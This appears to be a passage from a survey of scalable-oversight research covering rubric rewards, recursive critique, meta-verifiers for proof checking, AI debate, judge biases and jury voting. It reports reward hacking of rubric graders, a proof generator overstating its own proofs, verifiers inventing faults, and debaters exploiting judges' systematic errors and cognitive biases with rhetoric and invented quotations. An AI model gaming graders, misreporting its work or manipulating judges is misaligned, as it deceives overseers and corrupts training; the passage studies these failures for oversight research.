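Another approach uses criticism to reward the answering model. A rubric breaks a good answer into separate items that a model can check. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), another model writes a rubric for each question from a reference answer. It labels each item as essential, important, optional or a common pitfall, and gives it a weight.

Suppose answers to a question about chest pain are graded on three items: telling the person to seek urgent care (weight 5), explaining why (3) and being concise (1). If the reward is the share of the total weight earned, a short answer that recommends urgent care without a reason gets 6/9, or 0.67. Adding a false statement about a drug would not change the score, because no item covers it.

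A model can even write the rubric for its own work. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), researchers rewarded a model's reasoning using only rubrics the model proposed, without checking its final answers. Its accuracy on reasoning tasks rose steadily. It didn't improve when random scores replaced the rubrics, so the rubrics carried some information. The researchers tested their own method, on problems with known answers.

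*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines rubric-based training more critically, using medical and science questions. When weak models checked answers against the rubric, the trained model's score rose, but a panel of stronger models from other families didn't confirm the gains. Stronger checkers reduced this exploitation but didn't end it. Even with them, answers became more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant, and the graders found that overall quality had fallen when they judged without the rubric. The panel also consisted of models, so it may share some of the checkers' blind spots, although the researchers had calibrated it against medical and science experts.

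## Is a critique of a critique easier to judge than the work itself?

When the work is difficult, people may not be able to tell which objections from a critic such as CriticGPT are real and which are invented. Recursive critique adds further critics to assess those objections, but it works only if each judgement is easier than the one before.

Suppose a model writes a 30-page proof. A critic objects that step 14 divides by a number that could be zero, so the judge needs to examine only step 14. If that is still too hard, a second critic may point out that step 9 already rules out zero, and the judge can check step 9 instead. But if the first critic reports no faults, the judge would have to check the whole proof to find out whether the critic missed something.

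### Assistants that help people judge the next model

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a broader version of this idea called recursive reward modelling. Developers first train a model on a task that people can judge unaided. That model then helps people judge the next model, which does a harder task, and so on. For example, people training a model to write fantasy novels could use assistants to summarise the plot, follow how the characters develop and check the grammar, instead of reading every draft themselves. People can judge each of these smaller jobs, so developers can train the assistants on ordinary feedback.

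The assistants have to cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the ending makes sense, training gives the novel-writing model no incentive to write a sensible one. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose a list of things to check and another point out what is missing. They leave open whether one assistant's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next model.

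In iterated amplification, a related proposal, a person splits a question into smaller ones, copies of a model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, so its copies can handle harder questions in the next round. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested this on five artificial tasks, with a short program in place of the person. One task was to find where an item ends up when the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 63 times. To find the item's position after 40 shuffles, the program asks where it is after 20, then where an item starting from there would be after 20 more.

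The model learned these tasks almost as quickly as it did from correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, compared with tens of millions of correct answers. But accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of splitting, because a harder question depends on several correct answers from the level below. If each answer is right 99% of the time and a question depends on two, the result is right about 98% of the time. The program always split questions correctly, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could do the same with real problems.

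### Three levels of human critique

Both 2018 proposals build a judgement from many smaller ones. Recursive critique instead follows one chain of criticism, much as a debate follows one line of argument. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (this is not the Wen who led the 2024 study of RLHF). They hypothesised that judging a critique can be easier than writing one, just as checking an answer can be easier than producing it, and that the same is true at each further level.

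They recruited 32 university graduates, most of them experienced data annotators, to work on multiple-choice questions. Two people answered a question and explained their reasoning. A first-level critic read both answers, criticised them and gave an answer of their own. A second-level critic read the two answers and two first-level critiques, then did the same. On the mathematics and English reading tasks, a third-level critic also read two second-level critiques.

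A third-level verdict takes seven pieces of work: two answers, two first-level critiques, two second-level critiques and the verdict itself. To check whether the extra work alone explained the improvement, the researchers compared the verdict with majority votes that took about the same effort, using seven answers, five first-level critiques or three second-level critiques.

| Level | Maths: one person | Maths: equal-effort vote | English: one person | English: equal-effort vote |
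|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 66% | 86% | 49% | 57% |
| First-level critique | 83% | 88% | 58% | 63% |
| Second-level critique | 91% | 91% | 61% | 63% |
| Third-level critique | 94% | – | 67% | – |

Accuracy in mathematics rose from 66% to 94%, but a vote among seven separate answers reached 86%, so most of the gain could have come from asking more people. The remaining eight points are a real advantage for critique over voting. The evidence for the third level is much weaker, because each task had only 64 questions and the rise from 91% to 94% is a difference of two questions. On the three other tasks, which stopped at the second level, critique beat a vote among five answers by the equivalent of one to three questions.

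It is also unclear whether the judgements became easier. People grew more confident with each level. On English questions, they took 14 minutes at the third level compared with 18 for an answer, but on mathematics questions the time hardly changed. At every level, they could see the original question and all the earlier work, and their score depended on answering the question correctly. The experiment therefore shows that people answer better when they can compare earlier attempts. It doesn't separately test whether they can tell a sound critique from an unsound one, and no critic was trying to mislead them.

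### People judging AI critiques

In the second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B wrote the answers and critiques, and people gave only the final verdict. Wen and colleagues chose harder mathematics and English questions, on which the models did better than the annotators.

| Questions and model | People alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
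|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Maths, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People who had read two of the model's answers did better than both unaided people and the model in all four rows. This is encouraging for scalable oversight because the judges improved on the work of a model that was better at the task than they were on their own.

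In three of the four rows, people were less accurate at the third level (the last column) than at the second. People judging the model's answers were on average about five points more accurate than those answers, but at the third level they were only about two points more accurate than the critiques they were judging. The differences between levels are again small, probably one to five questions, so they don't prove that the third level does harm. They also don't support the hypothesis that judging keeps getting easier.

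### When both inputs are wrong

In the third experiment, models filled every role, and in most cases their critiques were no more accurate than their first answers. On mathematics questions that Qwen2.5-14B usually got wrong, its accuracy rose from 31.7% to 34.6% with one level of critique, but only to 35.2% with two and 35.9% with three. On questions about common misconceptions, the first level of critique raised accuracy from 25.7% to 39.6%, but the next two levels scored slightly lower than the first.

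The researchers also sorted the results by whether the two pieces of work that the critic had to compare were right. The table shows how often the critic then gave the correct answer:

| Model and level | Both right | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, first | 64.3% | 42.3% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, second | 89.8% | 46.5% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, third | 92.8% | 51.1% | 2.7% |
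| Qwen2.5-14B, first | 98.4% | 55.5% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, second | 97.1% | 55.7% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, third | 98.9% | 52.3% | 1.3% |

When both inputs were wrong, the models almost never recovered. When the inputs disagreed, Qwen picked the right one little more than half the time. A short calculation shows how little such a critic can add. Suppose two answers are each right 60% of the time, independently of each other. Both are right in 36% of cases, one is right in 48%, and both are wrong in 16%. With Qwen's first-level rates, the critic's accuracy is

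0.36 × 0.984 + 0.48 × 0.555 + 0.16 × 0.011 ≈ 0.62

That is a gain of two points for three times the work. If the two answers are always right or wrong together, accuracy is 0.60 × 0.984 + 0.40 × 0.011, or slightly below 60%, so the critique doesn't improve accuracy.

Errors in answers from the same model tend to be correlated. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods in which models learn from written feedback, cites several studies in which self-correction got worse when the critic had the same blind spots as the model it was criticising. More rounds of self-criticism won't supply a fact the model lacks.

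People seem to have been better at recovering when both earlier answers were wrong. If two human answers to the mathematics questions were each right 66% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 11% of questions. Always choosing the better answer would then give at most 89% accuracy, but the third-level critics reached 94%. So the critics probably worked out some answers that neither of the first two people had given.

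Wen and colleagues measured how accurate a judge is after reading critiques. They didn't train a model, so their experiments don't show what one would learn if the judge's verdicts were its reward.

### Training a checker for the proof checker

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained models with two levels of criticism. Every step of a mathematical proof matters, so developers can't grade a proof by comparing its last line with an answer key, as they do with many verifiable rewards. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score.

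They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a generally sound proof with small errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fatally flawed one scored 0. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is

R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

R_format is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. But this reward doesn't measure whether the listed faults are real, so the verifier could correctly score a bad proof as 0, justify the score with an invented fault and still receive the full reward.

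To prevent this, experts also scored the verifier's written analyses, and the researchers used these scores to train a meta-verifier. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became

R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's score for the analysis. A correct score with an entirely invented justification should now earn nothing. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for proofs stayed equally accurate. But the meta-verifier supplied the quality figures, and the verifier had been trained to score well with it, so some of the increase could be judge hacking.

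### Rewarding a model for admitting its mistakes

The researchers then trained a generator to write proofs, using the verifier's score as the reward. When they asked the generator to assess its own proof, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find faults. They therefore had it write a self-assessment after each proof and changed the reward to

R_format × (0.76 × R_proof + 0.24 × R_self)

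R_proof is the verifier's score for the proof. R_self is the accuracy of the generator's own score, calculated in the same way as R_score, multiplied by the meta-verifier's score for the self-assessment. If the layout is correct and the meta-verifier gives full marks, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
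| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator gets a higher reward for admitting a fault than for hiding it, and a still higher one for repairing it, but only if the verifier notices the fault. The formula rewards agreement with the verifier, which amounts to honesty only when the verifier is right. Suppose the verifier misses a fatal error in a proof and scores it 1. The generator can then get the full reward by calling the proof perfect, but gets only 0.76 if it correctly scores the proof 0.

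Experts originally scored both the proofs and the criticisms of proofs. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced them. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and each analysis that reported a fault went through several meta-verification checks. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a 1 if no reported fault was confirmed. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In their checks, the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement. The project therefore shows that models can take over scoring from experts after learning from them, but not that people who couldn't judge the proofs could have supervised the training.

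Experts graded the finished system's competition proofs. It earned gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved five of the six problems, and on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved four of the six and got partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. For each problem, the system began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

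These scores are strong evidence that a trained verifier can guide a model to correct proofs. They are weaker evidence about the meta-verifier, because Shao and colleagues don't report competition scores for a system trained without it. Other developers have since used meta-verification in limited ways. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) uses it to prepare training examples, but not when its system solves problems. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a meta-verifier rewards a verifier for finding the errors that experts have marked, so the meta-verifier can compare objections with an expert's notes instead of judging them unaided.

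### Do errors shrink or accumulate?

A second critic can remove faults that the first critic invented, but if it looks only at the reported faults, it can't find any that the first critic missed. Developers can catch more of these by checking the same work many times.

Suppose each check has a 20% chance of noticing a flaw in a bad proof and a 5% chance of inventing one in a good proof. A second critic dismisses 80% of the invented faults, but also 10% of the real ones. If every check is independent:

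| Method | Bad proofs caught | Good proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 20% | 5% |
| Ten checks, rejecting the proof if any reports a fault | 89% | 40% |
| The same ten checks, with a second critic confirming each fault | 86% | 10% |

Here the extra level removes most of the false alarms with little downside. The calculation fails if the checks share a weakness. Ten copies of a model that doesn't understand a theorem may all miss the same misuse of it, and an eleventh copy may confirm an objection based on the same misunderstanding.

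*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule of rejecting a proof if any check finds a flaw. Accuracy rose steadily with more checks, while majority voting barely helped. With the numbers above, a majority of ten checks would catch a bad proof less than 1% of the time.

They also examined a sample of cases in which a model rejected a proof that human graders had accepted. Of the 20 objections from a small Qwen3 model, 18 were unfounded, so a reliable second critic would have been very useful. Only two of GPT-5's 20 objections were unfounded, and in nine it found critical errors that the graders had missed. Human scores are therefore an imperfect standard for training a critic, even in mathematics.

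The second critic may add little if it is the same model as the first. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) used a model to label steps in mathematical solutions as right or wrong, then trained other models on the labels. The trained models were tested on finding the first wrong step and scored by F1, which balances accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions. Training on single checks gave a score of 63.9, and taking a majority vote on the verdict among 16 checks gave 66.6. Having the labelling model criticise and revise the winning check raised the score only from 66.6 to 66.9, while voting separately on each step gave 67.5. For models also trained to explain their judgements, the extra critique lowered the score from 65.0 to 63.7. Voting probably worked better here than for Huang and colleagues because the individual checks were more likely to notice the errors.

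Errors can build up faster in recursive reward modelling, where each model becomes a trusted supervisor of the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, assume that oversight succeeds only if every step does, so the chance of success is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each step has a 95% chance of success, four steps all succeed 81% of the time and ten all succeed 60% of the time. Using debates between language models, Engels and colleagues estimated a 51.7% chance of success when the final model is 400 Elo points stronger than the first supervisor. A judge choosing at random would be right 50% of the time. They played only single steps and calculated the rest, so the figure is a projection. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a later step corrects an earlier mistake, as people sometimes did in Wen and colleagues' first experiment.

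### Little evidence outside mathematics

Published tests of second-level critics outside mathematics are hard to find. Wen and colleagues did test them on reading and reasoning tasks, but without any training and on tasks that had agreed answers. *CAPE* (2025) describes a more general system with the same kind of check, and reports that it cut the rate of invented faults from 19% to 4%. That figure comes from the system's developers and needs independent confirmation.

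*AudioRSI* (2026) comes closer to a training test, though on another subject. It trains a model to reason about audio recordings and bases part of the reward on the model's own critiques. The researchers periodically replace the critic with a newer version of the model. Using a fixed outside judge instead lowered accuracy by about a point. Updating the critic every 200 or 500 steps worked about equally well, but every 1,000 steps lost most of the benefit and every 50 lost all of it. These results suggest that a critic needs to be updated often enough to keep up with the model it criticises, but not too often. They don't show whether a second critic would catch the first one's mistakes, because the experiment had only one level of criticism.

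Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model to review scientific papers, one with a single critic and one with a second critic checking the first. Experts who hadn't taken part in the training would then count the real faults each model missed and, separately, the false ones it reported, because a second critic could greatly reduce false objections without reducing the number of missed faults.

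## How do a judge's biases and prior beliefs affect the verdict?

A person or a model has to give the verdict however many critics a developer adds, and every judge starts with beliefs and habits of judgement. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in supervising AI systems. They argue that training relies on human judgement at every stage, but that researchers have hardly studied the psychology of that judgement. How much a bias harms training depends largely on whether it causes random or systematic errors.

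### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of being right on any question and makes mistakes only at random, such as through a lapse of attention. If nine such judges vote independently, the majority will be right 90% of the time, and with 25 judges this rises to 98%. Training averages over verdicts in a similar way, so a model can still learn to prefer correct answers, although it needs more examples than it would with a perfect judge.

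Another judge is also right 70% of the time, but has a misconception that causes systematic error, so they always get the same 30% of questions wrong. Asking this judge 25 times won't help, and neither will asking 24 other people who share the misconception.

Training can also make a judge's systematic error far more common than it was at the start. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct answers, 95% of wrong answers that include an impressive statistic, and 20% of other wrong answers. If only 5% of the model's wrong answers include such a statistic, the judge accepts about 24% of wrong answers overall, and a developer testing the judge would see little cause for alarm. But a wrong answer with a statistic earns an average reward of 0.95, while a correct answer earns 0.80, so training favours wrong answers with statistics. If the model ends up giving only those answers, 95% of the judge's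 verdicts will be wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case needs a limit on systematic error, both in people's judgements and in any model that imitates them, and a standard for how low that limit must be. On questions about AI research, they expect moral and emotional bias to be less of a problem than elsewhere, but still expect failures of reasoning.

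### Steering a debate towards the judge's mistakes

A debater chooses its own arguments, so it has some control over which question the judge finally answers. Suppose judges are wrong about 2% of questions, scattered at random, and a dishonest debater can choose among 100 lines of argument that each end in a different question. The chance that at least one of them ends in a question the judges get wrong is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

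High accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee high accuracy in debates. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes the questions people normally face from those that trained debaters would ask them. A developer can collect the debaters' questions by running debates, but can't assume that people answer them as accurately as ordinary ones.

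The post proposes a partial remedy, which assumes that judges are wrong on at most a small share, ε, of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The critic is allowed to choose a rule for rejecting some of the judge's answers and replace them with whatever it likes, as long as the rule covers no more than ε of all questions. If both debaters play perfectly, the proposer can win only with an argument that survives any set of errors of that size. A false claim that depends on one bad verdict will fail, because the critic will reject that verdict.

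The critic has to commit to its rule before the debate, but a rule covering every possible question is too large to write down. The post proposes saving a copy of the critic at the start. Whenever a question reaches the judge, the developer asks the copy whether to reject the answer, then resets it. The developer also tests the copy on sample questions to make sure it doesn't reject too many answers. This works only if the copy has already thought through a great deal before the debate begins, and the post leaves that problem unsolved.

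A commenter on the post raised a more basic difficulty. Suppose ε is 1% and the debate is about whether a particular bridge is safe. Questions about that bridge make up far less than 1% of everything a judge might be asked, so a critic who knows the topic could overrule the judge on all of them, and an honest proposer would lose. Choosing ε is also hard when nobody has the right answers to check the judges against. One suggestion in the discussion is to raise ε until debates stop producing useful work and then lower it slightly, which would set the limit by what is practical instead of by how often people are wrong.

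### Strong beliefs about COVID-19

Experiments can show how much judges' beliefs distort their verdicts if the researchers know what those beliefs are. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues started with 650 people and selected 34 who held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of them. These judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

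In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against a claim over three rounds. In the consultancies, a single copy argued for an assigned side. The judges could question the models, which could cite relevant sources. Each format had 448 sessions, lasting about 11 minutes on average.

| Judges | Before → after debate | Before → after consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
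| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

The study's best-known figure, 15.2 points, is how much more accurate mainstream judges were after a debate than after a consultancy. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points compared with their own first answers. Most of the remaining difference comes from consultancy, which lowered their accuracy by 7.5 points.

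Sceptical judges also improved by 7.0 points with debate, about as much as mainstream judges. Debate's lead over consultancy was small in this group and not statistically significant (p = 0.2), because consultancy helped them too. The results therefore show that a single, possibly wrong adviser did more harm to mainstream judges than to sceptical ones, not that debate works better for people with mainstream beliefs.

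Debate mainly helped judges keep right answers they already held. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Strongly held mistakes were harder to correct. When judges were at least 70% confident in a wrong answer, debate changed their minds 33.3% of the time and consultancy 41.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

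Judges were overconfident after both debates and consultancies, but less so after debates. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false), so lower scores are better. A judge who is 90% sure and right scores 0.01, one who is 90% sure and wrong scores 0.81, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The average was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so judges would have scored better after consultancies by always answering 50%.

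The two groups began the debate sessions with nearly the same accuracy (64.2% and 62.0%), which limits what the study can show about prejudice. People's general attitudes to COVID-19 seem to have had little to do with whether they knew if these particular claims were true. For example, someone can correctly believe that masks work without knowing how a cloth mask compares with a surgical one.

### False beliefs about unfamiliar inventions

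Carro and colleagues linked the belief and the claim more closely. Each of their ten topics had a general false belief that made specific false claims more plausible. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is more likely to believe that US policy in the 1970s focused on exploratory research than that it restricted an existing market.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and did not improve after consultancy, but this result comes from fairly few people. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 of the study's 507 participants, which would mean a net gain of 15 correct verdicts after debate.

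Another group read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered the debated question. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that people had revised the underlying belief. The evidence is weak because 58.4% is not significantly better than chance, and the margin of error on the difference between the groups is wide, from 15 points worse to 13 points better.

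Confident verdicts were somewhat more reliable. Among all the people who judged debates on the claim they were asked about, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% were right. Among those who were at least 75% confident, 74% were right, well below the 94% in Khan and colleagues' experiment. If a developer used only these confident verdicts as rewards, about a quarter of the rewards would still be wrong.

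### Giving a model a false belief

Carro and colleagues then replaced the people with models. In one condition, the models answered from what they already knew. In another, the researchers told them to adopt either the true or the false general belief, in equal numbers. The figures show accuracy before and after a debate, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
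|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Three small open models with no assigned belief all became less accurate after reading debates. Only Gemma 3 4B's drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was statistically significant.

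The paper's title says that weaker models don't correct their judgements through debate, which is fair on average. Still, without an assigned belief, all five models in the table were right at least 78.9% of the time after a debate, compared with 57.6% for people. The models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had little to learn from a debate and could be misled by it.

Assigning judges a belief strongly affected their accuracy before the debate. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91.4% of the time when told to hold the true belief and 13.1% when told to hold the false one. Debate slightly reinforced the assigned beliefs, moving accuracy to 93.4% and 8.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected itself most, but its accuracy with a false belief still rose only from 3.5% to 20.2%.

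Rahman and colleagues were much more optimistic about AI judges. They gave models human-like personas, including beliefs about COVID-19, and those judges reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for models with no persona. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because these figures compare different kinds of judge after a debate, while Carro and colleagues' main figures compare the same kind of judge before and after one.

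Carro and colleagues suggest that the remaining difference may depend on how strongly an assigned belief overrides what a model knows. In their experiment, the general belief overrode the model's knowledge almost completely because it nearly implied the answer. The beliefs about COVID-19 probably left the models more room to use their own knowledge, since those beliefs were little help in judging whether a particular claim was true. The 2025 debaters could also cite reference sources, and a debate is more useful when it gives the judge new information than when it has to overturn a conviction.

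Carro and colleagues prompted their models to answer authentically from the assigned point of view, but to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to a false belief may simply have been following the first half of that instruction. This makes the assigned beliefs a doubtful substitute for human prejudice, and the results without them are better evidence of how an AI judge would perform in training.

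### Rhetoric aimed at known biases

Prior beliefs are only one source of systematic error, and a debater may not know what they are. Habits of judgement that most people share, such as taking length for quality, are an easier target. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested four styles of argument designed to exploit them:

- anchoring, which uses information from early in the debate to frame what comes later
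- verbosity, which makes the case longer and adds an extra supporting reason
- fallacies, such as false dilemmas and hasty generalisations
- jargon, which makes an argument sound more expert without adding to it

The debates were about four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, over six speeches in total. Both had to stick to the facts of the story. For each story, the researchers produced one plain debate and 16 altered ones, in which one side used one of the styles. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the suspect they thought was guilty, with a $0.50 bonus for being right.

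The styles moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (p = 0.002, with a margin of error from 2.9 to 14.2). A side using one of the styles would therefore win about 59% of otherwise evenly matched debates. The estimates for the individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant alone, and they were too close together to show that any style worked better than another.

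The 8.6-point effect may be larger than it would be in an ordinary debate, because Liu and colleagues measured it using only rhetoric that had already swayed an AI judge. They first tried each altered debate on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one changed its verdict in favour of the altered side and none moved the other way. Otherwise, they wrote a new version.

The opponent also had no chance to object to fallacies added later. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's as they were in the plain debate, so rebuttals could address only the original arguments. Debate is supposed to work because an opponent exposes such tricks, and this experiment mostly removed that protection.

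However, the rhetoric was mild compared with what training might produce. The model that wrote it was given only a description of each style. It had no information about the individual judge and had not been trained to win human verdicts. The experiment shows that people are susceptible to these styles, but not how often trained debaters would discover them or whether a live opponent could neutralise them.

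Only 30% of participants could say which side had used a manipulative style. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This may mean that noticing the manipulation protects people from it. But the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, so some people may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges checklists or asking them to assess the evidence before they decide, as some researchers have recommended for courts, but didn't test either idea.

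Speaking order seemed to matter more than style. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In Kovařík and Carey's model, a large order effect is a sign that a debate isn't tracking the truth. However, the truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the first two may just have been easier. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having both debaters write at the same time and showing their arguments in both orders.

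### Persuasion with and without the truth

If true claims are easier to argue for, judges should do better as debaters become more persuasive, and Khan and colleagues found this with AI judges. But a debater can also become more persuasive in ways that work equally well for a lie. The studies from 2025 and 2026 contain evidence of both effects.

Rahman and colleagues' consultancies measure the persuasive power of a single model with no opponent. These are the sessions in which the consultant disagreed with the judge's first answer:

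| Judges | Wrong judge persuaded by a correct consultant | Right judge persuaded by a wrong consultant |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74.7% | 50.7% |
| Mainstream | 77.5% | 60.5% |
| Sceptical | 72.1% | 39.1% |

The truth had a clear advantage here, but a wrong consultant still converted half of the judges who had started with the right answer. The comparison is imperfect because judges who were right at first may have known more about the claim, making them harder to persuade. Mainstream judges were easier to persuade in both directions, so consultancy did them more harm.

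Liu and colleagues gave the styles to the accuser of the culprit as often as to the accuser of the innocent suspect, and measured the shift towards whichever side used them. A shift of this kind is not evidence that the side is right. If honest debaters win 60% of plain debates, and only the dishonest side then adopts such a style, an effect of the size that Liu and colleagues measured would reduce the honest side's share to about 51%, barely better than chance. If both sides use the style equally well, the effects may cancel out and the honest side may win about 60% again.

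A developer can't rely on a model's average persuasiveness to predict whether debates will become more accurate. Accuracy depends on how the model became persuasive and on whether an honest opponent can use the same methods or expose them. Training rewards any tactic that wins, and in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, critics learned to bluster and invent quotations because these sometimes worked on an AI judge.

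### Would a jury be harder to fool?

A developer could replace the single judge with several. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury could reduce the risk.

With the earlier numbers, one judge who is wrong on 2% of questions gives a liar with 100 lines of argument an 87% chance of finding a question that the judge gets wrong. If three judges are each wrong on 2% of questions and their mistakes are independent, at least two of them will be wrong on only about 0.12% of questions, and the liar's chance falls to 11%. If all three share the same misconceptions, the chance goes back to 87%.

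Under the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority vote becomes more accurate as independent judges join, provided each is right more than half the time. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2022), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, warn that in practice some judges may be right half the time or less. If nine independent judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 27% of the time, so adding judges makes the verdict less accurate than one judge's. This matters in debate because a dishonest debater will look for questions on which most people are wrong.

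Not every vote has to count equally. If a judge is right with probability p, and the judges' errors are independent, the best weight for that judge's vote is

log(p / (1 − p))

If each vote is weighted by the log-odds that the judge is right, a judge who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are each right 60% of the time. A judge who is right 50% of the time gets no weight, and a vote from a judge who is right less often than that counts toward the opposite verdict. But a developer who doesn't know the answers usually doesn't know how accurate each judge is either, and has to use a substitute such as the judges' own confidence.

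### Nine AI judges with about two votes

Independence is the hardest condition to meet, particularly for AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a panel of nine models whose majority was right 72.0% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority should have been right about 94% of the time. Questions that are hard for every judge explained only 6.8% of the gap. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

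The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. With the formula for effective votes that applied to copies of a model in multi-agent debate, nine judges are worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. *SLMJury* (2026) found much the same with small models that checked whether answers were correct. The researchers tried all ten possible juries of three from a group of five judges. The best was right 89.61% of the time, which is 0.06 points better than the best judge alone and took three times as much computing. Its strongest judges made mostly the same mistakes. Choosing judges with different weaknesses might help, but the developer would have to know in advance which questions each one gets wrong.

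### Testing juries after a debate

Carro and colleagues tested juries with both people and models. For the human juries, they grouped the verdicts that people had given individually after reading a debate and counted the votes. The accuracy of majority voting rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the voter's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for people in the study.

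These are the largest gains for people in the experiments, but most of the gain comes from the debate. The same people judging alone were right about 61% of the time. Ordinary voting raised that by only about one percentage point, and weighting votes by confidence raised it by about four. If there were 72 groups, which would fit the percentages, weighted voting got two more verdicts right than ordinary voting. Weighted voting is promising, but there is little evidence for it so far.

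Discussing the question after the debate didn't help human judges reach the right answer. Those who talked in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes, with a neutral coordinator, were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. In mixed groups, where one person deliberated with two models that argued for opposite answers, the human judges' accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase well within what chance could produce.

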